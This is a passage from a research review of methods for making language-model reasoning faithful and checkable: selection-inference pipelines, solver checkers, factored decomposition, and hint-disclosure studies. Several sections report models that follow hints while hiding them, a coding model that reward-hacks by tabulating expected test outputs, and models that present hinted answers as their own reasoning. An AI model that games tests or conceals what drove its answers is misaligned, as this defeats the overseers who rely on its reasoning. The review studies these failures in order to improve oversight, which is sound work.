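The full pipeline easily beats the proof-then-answer model, but the comparison makes the pipeline look better than it is. The proof-then-answer model scored 7.8% on Task 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something other than weak reasoning must have gone wrong.

The whole-proof model is a better comparison for measuring the effect of splitting the steps, because it uses the same halter and can use the same search. Without search, splitting the steps lowered accuracy on both science tasks and on the longer ProofWriter problems. At five steps, Selection-Inference scored 38.4% and the whole-proof model 44.6%. Both scores are below the 50% expected from a coin toss because "Unknown" counts as wrong, which also explains why the proof-then-answer model looks good in the five-step column.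 With search, Selection-Inference moved ahead on ProofWriter and was level on Task 1, but stayed 3.3 points behind on Task 2.

Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the halter and the search, which work with either kind of proof. The value function also transfers well. One trained only on science proofs brought ProofWriter accuracy to 88.0%, almost the same as with one trained on ProofWriter itself.

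### How often the models invented facts

The case for splitting the steps is stronger when it comes to made-up premises. These are the shares of science problems in which each method used a "fact" that was not in the context:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, then answer | 10% | 60% |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 3% | 0% |
| Whole proof + halter | 15% | 23% |
| Whole proof + halter + search | 18% | 40% |
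| Selection-Inference + halter, with or without search | 1% | 0% |

Creswell and Shanahan think the remaining 1% arose because the selection model sometimes wrote output in the wrong format. A program could filter out such output, so the 1% is not a real exception to the induction. EntailmentWriter also did well, so the low rates probably come from the labels rather than the separate inference call.

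On Task 2, search raised the whole-proof model's accuracy from 60.3% to 76.2%, but it also raised the share of problems with invented facts from 23% to 40%. The value function apparently scored some traces with invented premises higher, perhaps because a convenient invented premise makes a proof look more like a reference proof. With labels, the search had no such traces to choose from. This is a good reason to enforce a rule in code when a program will optimise against a learned score.

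A guarantee against invented facts matters less when training alone makes them rare. On ProofWriter, the proof-then-answer model invented facts in at most 1% of problems, and the whole-proof model in at most 4%. Both models had learned to stick to the context in a small artificial world where every statement has a similar form. The same training did not have this effect on the more varied science texts.

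The table's counts cover only premises, but an inference can also introduce an unsupported claim. On a question about instinctive behaviour, the pipeline selected the statements that doing chores is a learned characteristic and that inherited characteristics are the opposite of learned ones. It concluded that doing chores is an inherited characteristic. No later step used this false statement. The overall rate of unsupported claims must be higher than 1%, but the paper doesn't measure it.

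### Answering with the wrong context

If a system reasons from its context, it should fail when given the wrong context. Creswell and Shanahan tested this on Task 1 by replacing each problem's context with one from another problem. The accuracy of Selection-Inference with the halter fell from 72.4% to 9.4%, while the proof-then-answer model still answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and EntailmentWriter 23.0%.

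With four options, guessing gives about 25%, which is roughly what the baselines scored, so their scores alone don't prove that they were drawing on knowledge from training. Selection-Inference scored below chance because it could decline to answer. That is the right behaviour, but it is due partly to the halter and not only to separating selection from inference.

A second test shows the effect of abstention more clearly. Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts from ProofWriter contexts and left only the rules, so that no valid trace was possible. Selection-Inference with the halter was right 29.5% of the time, the proof-then-answer model 61.2% and EntailmentWriter 53.4%. Removing the facts lowered Selection-Inference's accuracy by 48.8 points, the proof-then-answer model's by 4.3 and EntailmentWriter's by 0.1. Creswell and Shanahan conclude that only Selection-Inference reliably uses its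 trace.

They also report that the pipeline returned "Unknown" for 69.7% of these problems. It answered the other 30.3%, and 29.5% of all the problems were answered correctly, so it was right about 97% of the time when it did answer. It did this without the facts that any valid proof would need, so it must have found a shortcut. Creswell and Shanahan suspect that the proof-then-answer model looked for a rule whose conclusion matched the question. The pipeline could do the same if the selection model picked such a rule and the inference model stated its conclusion as a fact.

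If the pipeline had tossed a coin whenever it returned "Unknown", it would have scored about 64% without the facts, slightly more than the proof-then-answer model, and about 89% with the full context. By this estimate, the facts raised the pipeline's score by about 25 points, far more than they raised the baselines' scores but only half of the published difference.

### Giving the inference step to a solver

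One way to make every inference valid is to have other software do the inference instead of the language model. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a model translates the question into a program, and an ordinary interpreter or planner runs the program to get the answer. For a word problem about cars in a parking lot, the model writes Python that sets one variable to 3 and another to 2 and adds them. For household tasks, it writes a goal in a planning language, and a planner finds the actions. The program also includes comments in plain English that split the question into smaller ones and mark which depend on which.

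With OpenAI's Codex, this method was more accurate than chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. The average gain was 18.1 points on logical inference, 4.4 on mathematical word problems, 4.0 on questions that require combining several facts, and 1.9 on planning.

The answer comes from running the program, so the program is a faithful explanation of that last stage. It does not explain the translation stage before it, in which a single call receives the whole question and writes everything that determines the answer. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model wrote from memory that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and water 1. The interpreter compared the two numbers correctly but could not check them. The program's comments are no safeguard either, because in the main experiments nothing forced them to match the code. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*,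 a project page from the University of Pennsylvania's ASSET Center, lists making the translation stage interpretable as the open challenge.

*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic puzzles, whose reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The solver guarantees the inferences, but a model still supplies the premises. Selection-Inference leaves the inferences to a model and guarantees only that the premises are quoted word for word.

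### Checking steps that a model has written

A solver can also check reasoning that the model writes in ordinary language. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates each step of a chain of thought into a formula. A solver then tests whether the formula follows from what the chain has already established, contradicts it, or does neither. If it does neither, the language model proposes a missing premise from the documents or from common sense, and the solver tries again. Steps can fail because they contradict earlier statements, lack adequate support that the system can find, or can't be translated.

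For example, a chain of thought about a tax question says that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his year of birth until the system adds a premise about ages:

$$\forall x, y.\; \mathrm{age}(x, y) \leq y - \mathrm{birthYear}(x)$$

If the step had said "at most 15", this premise would fail to support it but wouldn't contradict it, because a person aged 14 satisfies both limits. Feng and colleagues write that it would be a contradiction. Even the designers of a checker can misread a one-line formula, and a supervisor who is supposed to read many of them could too.

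They tested the system on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check is good evidence of a correct answer on ProofWriter, but in biomedicine it raises the odds only slightly. Failing the check is not strong evidence of an error. In tax law, about five in six of the correct answers came with a chain that failed, most often because a step lacked adequate support. Some of those steps may seem reasonable to a lawyer.

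The added premises also need checking, because the system writes them to make a step pass. A second model judged them and accepted 83.9% of the common-sense premises in tax law. A person still has to decide whether the listed premises are true, but this is a shorter and clearer job than reading the whole argument.

Some systems apply the check earlier. In LogicGuide, by Poesia and colleagues, a symbolic system tracks what the model has established and, as Feng and colleagues note, constrains what it can write next. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check every step before the model writes the next one. Each step lists its premises, any background assumptions and its conclusion. A solver looks for a case in which the premises and assumptions are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the step is valid. The program combines this result with a test of whether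 the premises come from the problem:

$$\mathrm{score} = \lambda \cdot \mathrm{fidelity} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \mathrm{verification}$$

If the score is too low, the program discards the step and prompts the model again with a description of what went wrong. The score serves the same purpose as Creswell and Shanahan's value function, but a large part of it comes from a logical test instead of resemblance to reference proofs.

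On ProofWriter, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini from 54.3% to 79.9% and cut its share of unverified steps from 37.5% to 23.8%. Results varied between models. For Gemini 2.5, the share of unverified steps fell from 75.6% to 27.8% on one set of logic problems but rose on three others, including tax law, where it went from 55.0% to 68.4%. Without any intervention, GPT-5-nano answered every ProofWriter question correctly, but 24.6% of its steps went unverified. ProofWriter's problems are simple and artificial, so many of those steps were probably sound and went unverified because the translation or the solver failed.

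A model can also write its steps directly in a checkable form. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) uses a format in which each step has an identifier, the premises or earlier steps it depends on, one new formula and the rule that produces it. This is very close to the 2022 definition of a step, and a program can test whether the trace is connected just by looking up the identifiers. But the prompt has the model reason freely first and list the steps afterwards, so the list can be valid even if the model reached its answer some other way.

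### What translation into logic can get wrong

All of these checkers test a formula, which may not mean the same as the sentence it translates. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can prove that the translated steps follow from the translated premises, but can't guarantee that either the original reasoning or the premises are correct.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) sorts bad translations into three kinds. In *error induction*, a correct step becomes a false formula, so the checker raises a false alarm. In *silent correction*, an incorrect step becomes a true formula, so the checker accepts a mistake. *Semantic drift* covers any other change of meaning. Silent correction is the most dangerous for a supervisor, because the check is meant to catch mistakes.

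They measured it using 12,784 reasoning steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as free of errors. A language model made a small change to each step so that it no longer held, and eight systems then translated both versions into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. If an automatic prover could prove the translation of an altered step, the translator had almost certainly repaired the mistake. In one case, an altered step contained the equation $3^x = 5$, and a translator called Kimina declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the invalid step became a provable theorem. Kimina had correctly made $x$ a real number when it translated the original step.

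All four specialised translators often corrected mistakes silently, and the one that handled correct steps best did so most often on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training the translators to produce statements that a prover can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did so much less often. The tests cover only mathematics, where the language is already fairly precise. They also can't detect semantic drift, so a translator that turned every correct step into "0 = 0" and every incorrect one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

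Ordinary language adds ambiguity, which *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, identifies as a basic obstacle to using it with automatic reasoning tools. One of the three faulty ProofWriter traces is a good example. Under its rule, the cat is cold if "something eats the cat and it needs the dog". The word "it" could refer to whatever eats the cat, or to the cat:

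$$\forall x.\; \mathrm{eats}(x, \mathrm{cat}) \land \mathrm{needs}(x, \mathrm{dog}) \rightarrow \mathrm{cold}(\mathrm{cat})$$

$$\forall x.\; \mathrm{eats}(x, \mathrm{cat}) \land \mathrm{needs}(\mathrm{cat}, \mathrm{dog}) \rightarrow \mathrm{cold}(\mathrm{cat})$$

The trace uses the facts that the tiger eats the cat and the cat needs the dog. Its step is invalid under the first formula and valid under the second. The reference proof shows that the cat eats itself, which is necessary only under the first formula. A solver would judge the step correctly under either formula, but it can't determine which formula the sentence means.

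Independent translations can expose some of these choices. *HyperLogic* (2026) is a set of difficult Chinese logic problems with answers computed by a solver. It relies on separate translations by two models, several rounds of auditing, and review by human experts. Even so, the paper warns that a solver can run correctly and still return an answer that doesn't reflect the original text.

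## Factored decomposition: answering subquestions in isolation

Selection-Inference and its successors reason from a supplied context, and their guarantees concern which statements the model may take from it. Many questions come with no documents, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tried a restriction that suits this case. In *factored decomposition*, one call breaks a question into simpler subquestions, other calls answer each subquestion without seeing the original question, and a last call combines the results. The name comes from factored cognition, the older hypothesis that people can split large tasks into small, mostly independent ones.

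The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, wanted to know whether answering the subquestions in isolation would make the written reasoning a better guide to how the model reached its answer. They compared factored decomposition with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate format, in which the model writes the subquestions and their answers in one output.

### One question in three formats

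One worked example in their prompts concerns the basketball player who holds the NBA's all-time scoring record, and asks for his wife's maiden name. The choices are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor. (Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, born Lew Alcindor, held the record until 2023.)

In chain of thought, the model writes that the record holder is LeBron James, that his wife is Savannah Brinson, and that her maiden name is therefore Brinson. A follow-up message asks for the most likely answer, and the model picks Brinson with the question, the choices and the reasoning all in its context.

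In the intermediate format, *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes subquestions and answers each in turn: who holds the record (LeBron James), what his wife's first name is (Savannah), and what Savannah James's maiden name is (Brinson). The text has a stricter layout, but the model still has all of it in its context at every step.

Factored decomposition needs eight calls for the same question. Each also receives instructions and examples, which the table omits.

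| Call | What the call receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose | The question and the four choices | "Which NBA player has the all-time scoring record?", "Who is the wife of [answer 1]?", "What is the maiden name of [answer 2]?" |
| Answer | The first subquestion | LeBron James |
| Decompose | The earlier exchange and answer 1 | The second subquestion with "LeBron James" filled in, and the third |
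| Answer | "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" | Savannah James |
| Decompose | The earlier exchange and answer 2 | The third subquestion with "Savannah James" filled in |
| Answer | "What is the maiden name of Savannah James?" | Brinson |
| Decompose | The earlier exchange and answer 3 | A marker that the list is finished |
| Recompose | The question, the choices, and the three subquestions with their answers | Brinson |

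The input to the call that returns "Brinson" doesn't indicate that the original question was about basketball or that Alcindor was one of the choices. The call can also return "Unknown" if it lacks the information to answer. After each round, the decomposition call can rewrite or drop the remaining subquestions.

The instructions tell the model to make every subquestion self-contained, because someone else will answer it without seeing the original problem. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense on its own, got no answer, and then repeated it.

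The question in a shorter example from the same prompts is whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States. Its only subquestion repeats it word for word. An isolated call answers yes, and the trace doesn't show how the call reached that answer. Factored decomposition therefore shows reasoning only down to the level of subquestions, and the decomposition call determines how small those are.

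### What isolation blocks

Let $Q$ be the user's whole message, $q_1, \dots, q_n$ the subquestions in their final wording, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ their answers, and $A$ the final answer. If we ignore the drafts of the list and treat the subquestions as arriving one by one, a run factorises as

$$p(A, q_{1:n}, a_{1:n} \mid Q) = p(A \mid Q, q_{1:n}, a_{1:n}) \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(a_k \mid q_k)\; p(q_k \mid Q, q_{1:k-1}, a_{1:k-1})$$

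None of the factors for the subanswers includes the message $Q$. If the user adds a remark suggesting a wrong answer, it can influence a subanswer only if a subquestion passes it on. In the other two formats, the remark is in the model's context while it writes every step.

But $Q$ does appear in the factors for the subquestions and the final answer. The first call could generate subquestions that favor the user's suggestion, and the last call could output the suggested answer regardless of the subanswers. Selection-Inference also has the first weakness, because its selection call receives the question.

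### Three tests of the written reasoning

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA require combining several facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The model had the same base as Claude 1.3, and all three formats used the same 14 example questions.

In the truncation test, the program cuts off the reasoning before the first step and then after each step, and prompts the model for an answer each time. If the model already gives its eventual answer after the first step, the later steps probably contributed little. The researchers plotted the percentage of unchanged answers against the share of the reasoning the model had received. The score is the area between this curve and the 100% line, so a higher score means the model needs more of its reasoning.

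In the corruption test, another model call rewrites one step of the reasoning so that it is wrong, the model continues from there, and the program checks whether the final answer changes. The test repeats this for three randomly chosen steps in each piece of reasoning. As with the wrong-context test of Creswell and Shanahan's pipeline, a system that uses its material should respond when that material changes.

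The bias test adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. In one version, the user writes "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong choice, and adds that they are curious to hear what the model thinks. In the other, the correct choice in every worked example is "A", and the researchers score only questions whose correct answer is something else. A drop in accuracy shows that the bias influenced the model. If the reasoning never mentions the bias, it omits part of the cause. The researchers never saw the model mention either bias in the samples they read.

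| Measure | Chain of thought | One-output decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Corruption sensitivity | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change, suggested wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change, examples always "A" | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Average of the two accuracy changes | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

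With worked examples but no reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. Factored decomposition therefore achieved about a third of the accuracy gain that chain of thought did.

The middle column helps separate the effect of writing subquestions from the effect of isolating them. Writing subquestions produced most of the gain in corruption sensitivity, raising it from 9.6% to 28.7%, and isolation added another 4.9 points. For truncation, isolation produced most of the gain. Writing subquestions without isolating them also made the model more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, and only isolation reduced this. The 9.2-point drop that remained is substantial, and the average of −3.6 understates it because it includes a small gain in the "A" test that the researchers attribute to noise.

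The comparison is slightly confounded because the final prompt also differs. In factored decomposition, it tells the model that the subanswers are definitely correct and that it should defer to them entirely. The other formats only ask for the most likely answer given the preceding text. Some of the extra sensitivity may come from the instruction to defer. That instruction is a legitimate way to make a model use its subanswers, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

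The researchers estimate that more than two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained mistakes that should almost certainly have changed the answer. They infer that their scores understate how much the model relies on its reasoning. However, if the estimate holds for factored decomposition, the answer should have changed in at least two-thirds of cases but did so in only one-third. The last call therefore seems to have kept its original answer in about half of the cases where the subanswers supported a different one. It could do this because it could see the question.

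Isolation can also improve a score without making the model's reasoning more faithful. In another experiment, users described their views and then asked the model's opinion on philosophy, politics or language technology. A model that did not pander to users would disagree with them about half the time. The model disagreed 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain of thought. However, it openly reasoned about what the user believed, so its pandering was not hidden. The researchers think factored decomposition did better mainly because its subquestions left out who was asking, and they don't count the result as evidence of greater faithfulness.

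### Why sensitivity to edits is not proof

If a model's answer never changes when someone alters its written reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't affect the answer. If the answer does change, that is weaker evidence that the original reasoning produced the original answer, because it shows only that written reasoning can influence the model.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that models can mostly reach their answers without written reasoning and still change those answers when the reasoning is altered. They tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, including whether a statement about history contains an anachronism. Just before a model began to write its reasoning, they recorded its activations (the numbers passing through the network) and used a simple classifier to predict its eventual answer. On the anachronism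 questions, the classifier was almost perfect for all five models. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers to these questions, so the models mostly didn't need it. But when Cox and colleagues substituted reasoning that led to the wrong answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

In a corruption test alone, those models would appear to rely heavily on their reasoning. A truncation test would measure that reliance better, because it includes the case with no reasoning at all. The truncation result for factored decomposition is therefore more informative than the corruption result, even though the improvement looks smaller.

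The researchers also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. In one case, a model that had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi now accepted it, claiming that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A reader could catch both kinds of error, but couldn't tell from the text that changing the activations had caused them.

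An unchanged answer can also be misleading, because the model may have noticed the mistake in an altered step and corrected it, which is a good use of its reasoning. Jia and Mu tried to separate such self-correction from cases where the model silently ignores the step. They tested four versions of the instructions for the model that judged the continuations, and the share of recovered answers it classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Whether the final answer was wrong didn't depend on the judge's instructions. The tests can therefore establish fairly firmly how often an inserted mistake leads to a wrong answer, but they provide much less evidence about what happens in the other cases.

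Measurements of a model's activations give the edit tests some support. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) used an edit test to sort cases in which a small model, Qwen 3-4B, judged whether requests for music playlists were harmful. They then tracked a pattern in the activations that distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. Inserting a flawed step shifted this pattern for many steps in cases where edits to the reasoning affected the outcome, but only slightly and briefly in cases where they didn't. Li and colleagues state that passing such a test doesn't prove that the model relies only on its written reasoning, or that it has written down everything relevant. The model could depend on every written step and also on a hint it doesn't mention.

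### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) divides faithfulness into three requirements that make these gaps easier to see. Let $Q$ be the prompt, $T$ the written reasoning and $A$ the answer. Information relevant to the answer should travel along $Q \to T \to A$, and none should pass directly from $Q$ to $A$.

*Sufficiency* means that the reasoning settles the answer. In terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty,

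$$H(A \mid T) \text{ is low}$$

*Completeness* means that someone who has the reasoning learns nothing more about the answer from the prompt:

$$I(Q; A \mid T) = H(A \mid T) - H(A \mid Q, T) \approx 0$$

*Necessity* means that the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so that changing $T$ changes $A$. Establishing this requires intervening on the reasoning, as the truncation and corruption tests do, because no formula applied to finished transcripts can show it.

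Sufficiency, necessity and completeness are independent. If a model decides on an answer and then writes a convincing argument for it, the argument is sufficient but not necessary. If the model uses both its argument and a hint that the argument omits, the argument is necessary but not complete. A model that gives the same answer whatever the prompt trivially satisfies completeness, because the prompt has no uncertainty left to remove.

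To estimate completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues stop the part of the network that writes the answer from reading either the prompt or the reasoning. They then measure how far the distribution of answers moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{direct effect} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid Q, T) \,\|\, p(A \mid T)\big)$$

$$\text{necessity} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid Q, T) \,\|\, p(A \mid Q)\big)$$

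A small direct effect indicates completeness, and a large value in the second formula indicates necessity. The researchers tested the measures on two models. When a hint had changed its answer, one model admitted following the hint 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. The necessity formula ranked the two models in the wrong order, so necessity is hard to measure even with full access to a model. The researchers mainly rely on a different measure, which ranked the models correctly and is based on how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token's internal representation.

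The last call in factored decomposition receives the original question and the answer choices as well as the subquestions and subanswers, so the pipeline's structure doesn't guarantee completeness. It would if that call received only the subquestions and subanswers.

The last call often needs to see the original question because the subanswers alone are not enough. For example, one test question asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The subanswers, that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, don't show whether the right answer is yes or no without the question. A designer could require a final subquestion whose answer settles the original question, such as whether 1996 is before 2004. One of the worked examples already ends this way, with "What is the sum of 7 and 9?", and a call that saw only the reply and the choices could pick 16. Creswell and Shanahan's halter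 works in much the same way, and its mistakes suggest that such a change would reduce accuracy somewhat.

Some traces aren't sufficient to explain the answer, even together with the question. Asked when you should watch out for vampires, the pipeline collected four subanswers: vampires do not exist, they are active at night, the phase of the moon affects them, and the time to watch out is during a new moon. The choices included "never", "at night" and "in dark places", and the last call chose "in dark places". A new moon makes the night dark, but the first two subanswers support "never" and "at night", and the trace doesn't show why the model chose neither.

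Even if the direct path were closed, the first call could still slant the trace. Suppose a user asks the basketball question and suggests that the answer is Alcindor. The first call could ask what Kareem Abdul-Jabbar's surname was at birth, and an isolated call would correctly answer Alcindor. If the last call then chose Alcindor because of that subanswer, the trace would be sufficient, complete and necessary, but would not mention the suggestion. This is the same problem as one-sided selection. A reader might notice that the subquestion is strange, but only by comparing it with the original question.

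### A leak below the level of text

The factorisation above also assumes that calls pass only text to one another. This is true of an ordinary interface, but a developer who runs the model on their own hardware can violate this assumption while trying to save time.

Current language models are transformers, which compute a set of vectors for each token in a prompt. A token's vectors depend on the tokens before it, and later tokens draw on these vectors instead of the raw text. Many systems store the vectors to avoid recomputing them. The usual method, prefix caching, reuses them only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one, so the results are the same as if the model had processed the whole prompt from scratch.

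Bai and Eisner (2025), in *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography*, go further and reuse a message's stored vectors in a different prompt, after different text. This reduced the wait for the first token of a reply by a factor of 2.0 to 6.2. Whole runs were only about 3% faster in their three main tests, though they were more than twice as fast in some configurations. However, a message's vectors still reflect the context in which the model wrote it, so a second call that receives them gains indirect access to the first call's private context, even if the words of the message reveal nothing.

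They measured this leak with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two players, Alice and Bob, both run by Llama 3.1 8B, make private plans, talk for two rounds, and then choose. Bob should see only his own instructions and plans and what the players say to each other. The table shows how often he cooperated when he read Alice's messages as fresh text, when he received her stored vectors, and when the researchers had also trained the model to imitate its normal behaviour.

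| Alice's secret instruction | Fresh text | Stored vectors | Stored vectors, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 63.9% | 76.8% |
| Always cooperate | 87.7% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Always defect | 72.8% | 46.7% | 68.3% |

Bob's cooperation fell most when Alice was told to defect, as expected if her reasoning had leaked to him. But it also fell when she was told to cooperate, so he wasn't simply reading her intentions. When asked to predict her choice, he showed no sign of knowing it. Bai and Eisner suspect that her private deliberation about defecting made him more inclined to defect. Further tests that leaked only her instructions or only her plan weakly supported this explanation. The training removed most of the effect, but Bai and Eisner warn that it provides no strict guarantee.

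In factored decomposition, reusing vectors would be dangerous between the first call and the isolated ones. The model writes the subquestion "What is the maiden name of Savannah James?" with the original question, the choices and any suggestion from the user in its context. If the program passed on the stored vectors for that sentence, all of these could influence the isolated call, and the recorded text would look the same. To keep the calls separate, the program has to send only the words and have the model process them again.

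### Training a single model to use its reasoning

Jia and colleagues try to get some of the same benefit without separate calls. They start from standard reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several attempts at a problem, a program scores the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This rewards any route to a high score, including a shortcut that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

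The four methods change only how the model learns from its attempts and their scores. The *update mask* blocks the direct connection from the prompt to the answer while the program computes the update. The *gradient mask* leaves that connection in place but prevents the update from strengthening it. *CoT Gradient* allows only positions in the written reasoning to contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, so that relying on it helps less.

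In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter model was trained on arithmetic problems that came with a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. The hint was right 75% of the time. Under standard training, the model learned to follow the hint, reached about 75% accuracy, and seldom mentioned the hint. All four methods made the model mention the hint's value much more often. With CoT Gradient, it also did considerably better on problems where the hint was wrong.

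In a second experiment, models repaired faulty code and received rewards for passing tests they could see. With every method, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. With standard training, the model almost never revealed the trick in its reasoning, and the gradient mask didn't help. The other three methods made the model write the table in its reasoning much more often, most consistently with CoT Gradient. The model still cheated, but a supervisor could now catch it by reading the reasoning. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

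The third experiment tested whether the behavior carries over to a situation not seen in training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints after training. CoT Gradient matched standard training in accuracy on problems without hints, and the two versions followed wrong hints about equally often. But when the model followed a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 90% of the time with CoT Gradient, while under standard training such mentions became rarer as training went on.

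This compares well with factored decomposition, which lost 4.2 points of accuracy and needed many more calls. However, the trained model can still read the whole prompt when it answers. Training discourages this direct path, but the only evidence that the path stays unused comes from tests like these. Viteri and colleagues' Markovian training removes the path by withholding the question when the model answers, though the reasoning itself can still be slanted. The masks also take a lot of computation because they don't work with the fast attention methods that large models depend on, and the researchers couldn't use them in the third experiment.

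### How open ordinary chains of thought are now

The value of either approach depends on how bad the alternative is, and models have changed a great deal since 2023. Recent studies mostly test models by giving them hints and, where a hint changed the answer, checking whether its influence is disclosed in the chain of thought.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. It also varied by hint, from 79.4% for information from a stolen answer key to 53.9% for an expert's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

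These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The figures above come from a judge model that checked for signs that the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which counted certain key phrases as acknowledgements and sent only the remaining cases to judge models, gave 82.6% overall. It gave 97.3% for expert opinions, so the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not present the professor's view as a reason for their answer. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, where Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, and the served model may have changed, so the difference doesn't show that the model became more honest.

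The final answers shown to users disclose much less than the reasoning does. A rough keyword count found hints mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

A more encouraging result concerns hints that a model can follow only by doing a calculation. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that a model has to write down any calculation it can't do internally, which lets a reader see it, but they tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). Simple hints gave a wrong answer in a tag next to the question, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. They counted how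 often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint.

With simple hints, this excess was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and ranged from 3 to 38 across all the models. With complex hints, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most of the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but nearly always said so. Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models couldn't work out complex hints silently or were just less willing to act on a hint once they had to reason about it.

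They also checked which calculations require writing. Most of the models needed to write out multiplications of large numbers. GPT-5.5 partly needed to, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did, gaining at most 12 percentage points in accuracy from writing out its work. So a more capable model can leave more of its work unwritten. In these tests the models usually disclosed a hint even when they could have decoded it silently, but they didn't have to, so further training could remove the habit. Of four versions of OLMo 3 saved at successive stages of training, the one trained on example responses was the most open about following hints. It often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and said that it was deferring to the hint. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between responses, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an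 argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own.

If Emmons and colleagues are right, factored decomposition limits what a supervisor can see. It breaks a hard question into subquestions easy enough to answer without written working, so the supervisor has to rely on the record of subquestions and subanswers. As with one-sided selection, that record probably becomes less informative as models get better at solving the whole problem in the first call.

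## Ought's paper-reading pipelines: sourced answers and repair of failing steps

When an isolated call answers a subquestion from memory, a reader has nothing to check the answer against. Answers to questions about published papers are easier to check because the correct answer should be in the text. Ought, a non-profit research lab, designed its research assistant Elicit for such questions and counted about 1,500 monthly users in 2021. Ought's staff also developed a method for finding which step of a pipeline caused a wrong answer.

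### Rank, then answer

A user of Elicit typed in a question and got a table of papers, with a note on what each one implied about the question. Ought (2022) described how Elicit produced the table. The program dropped words such as "the" and "and" from the question and used the rest as keywords to fetch the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers from Semantic Scholar, a research database. Two language models ranked the papers by relevance, one after the other, and the program kept the top eight. A version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples, then wrote each paper's note from its abstract. Ought changed the heading of the notes column from "Answer to your question" to "Takeaway from abstract" because the old one sounded too strong and left users unsure where the answer came from.

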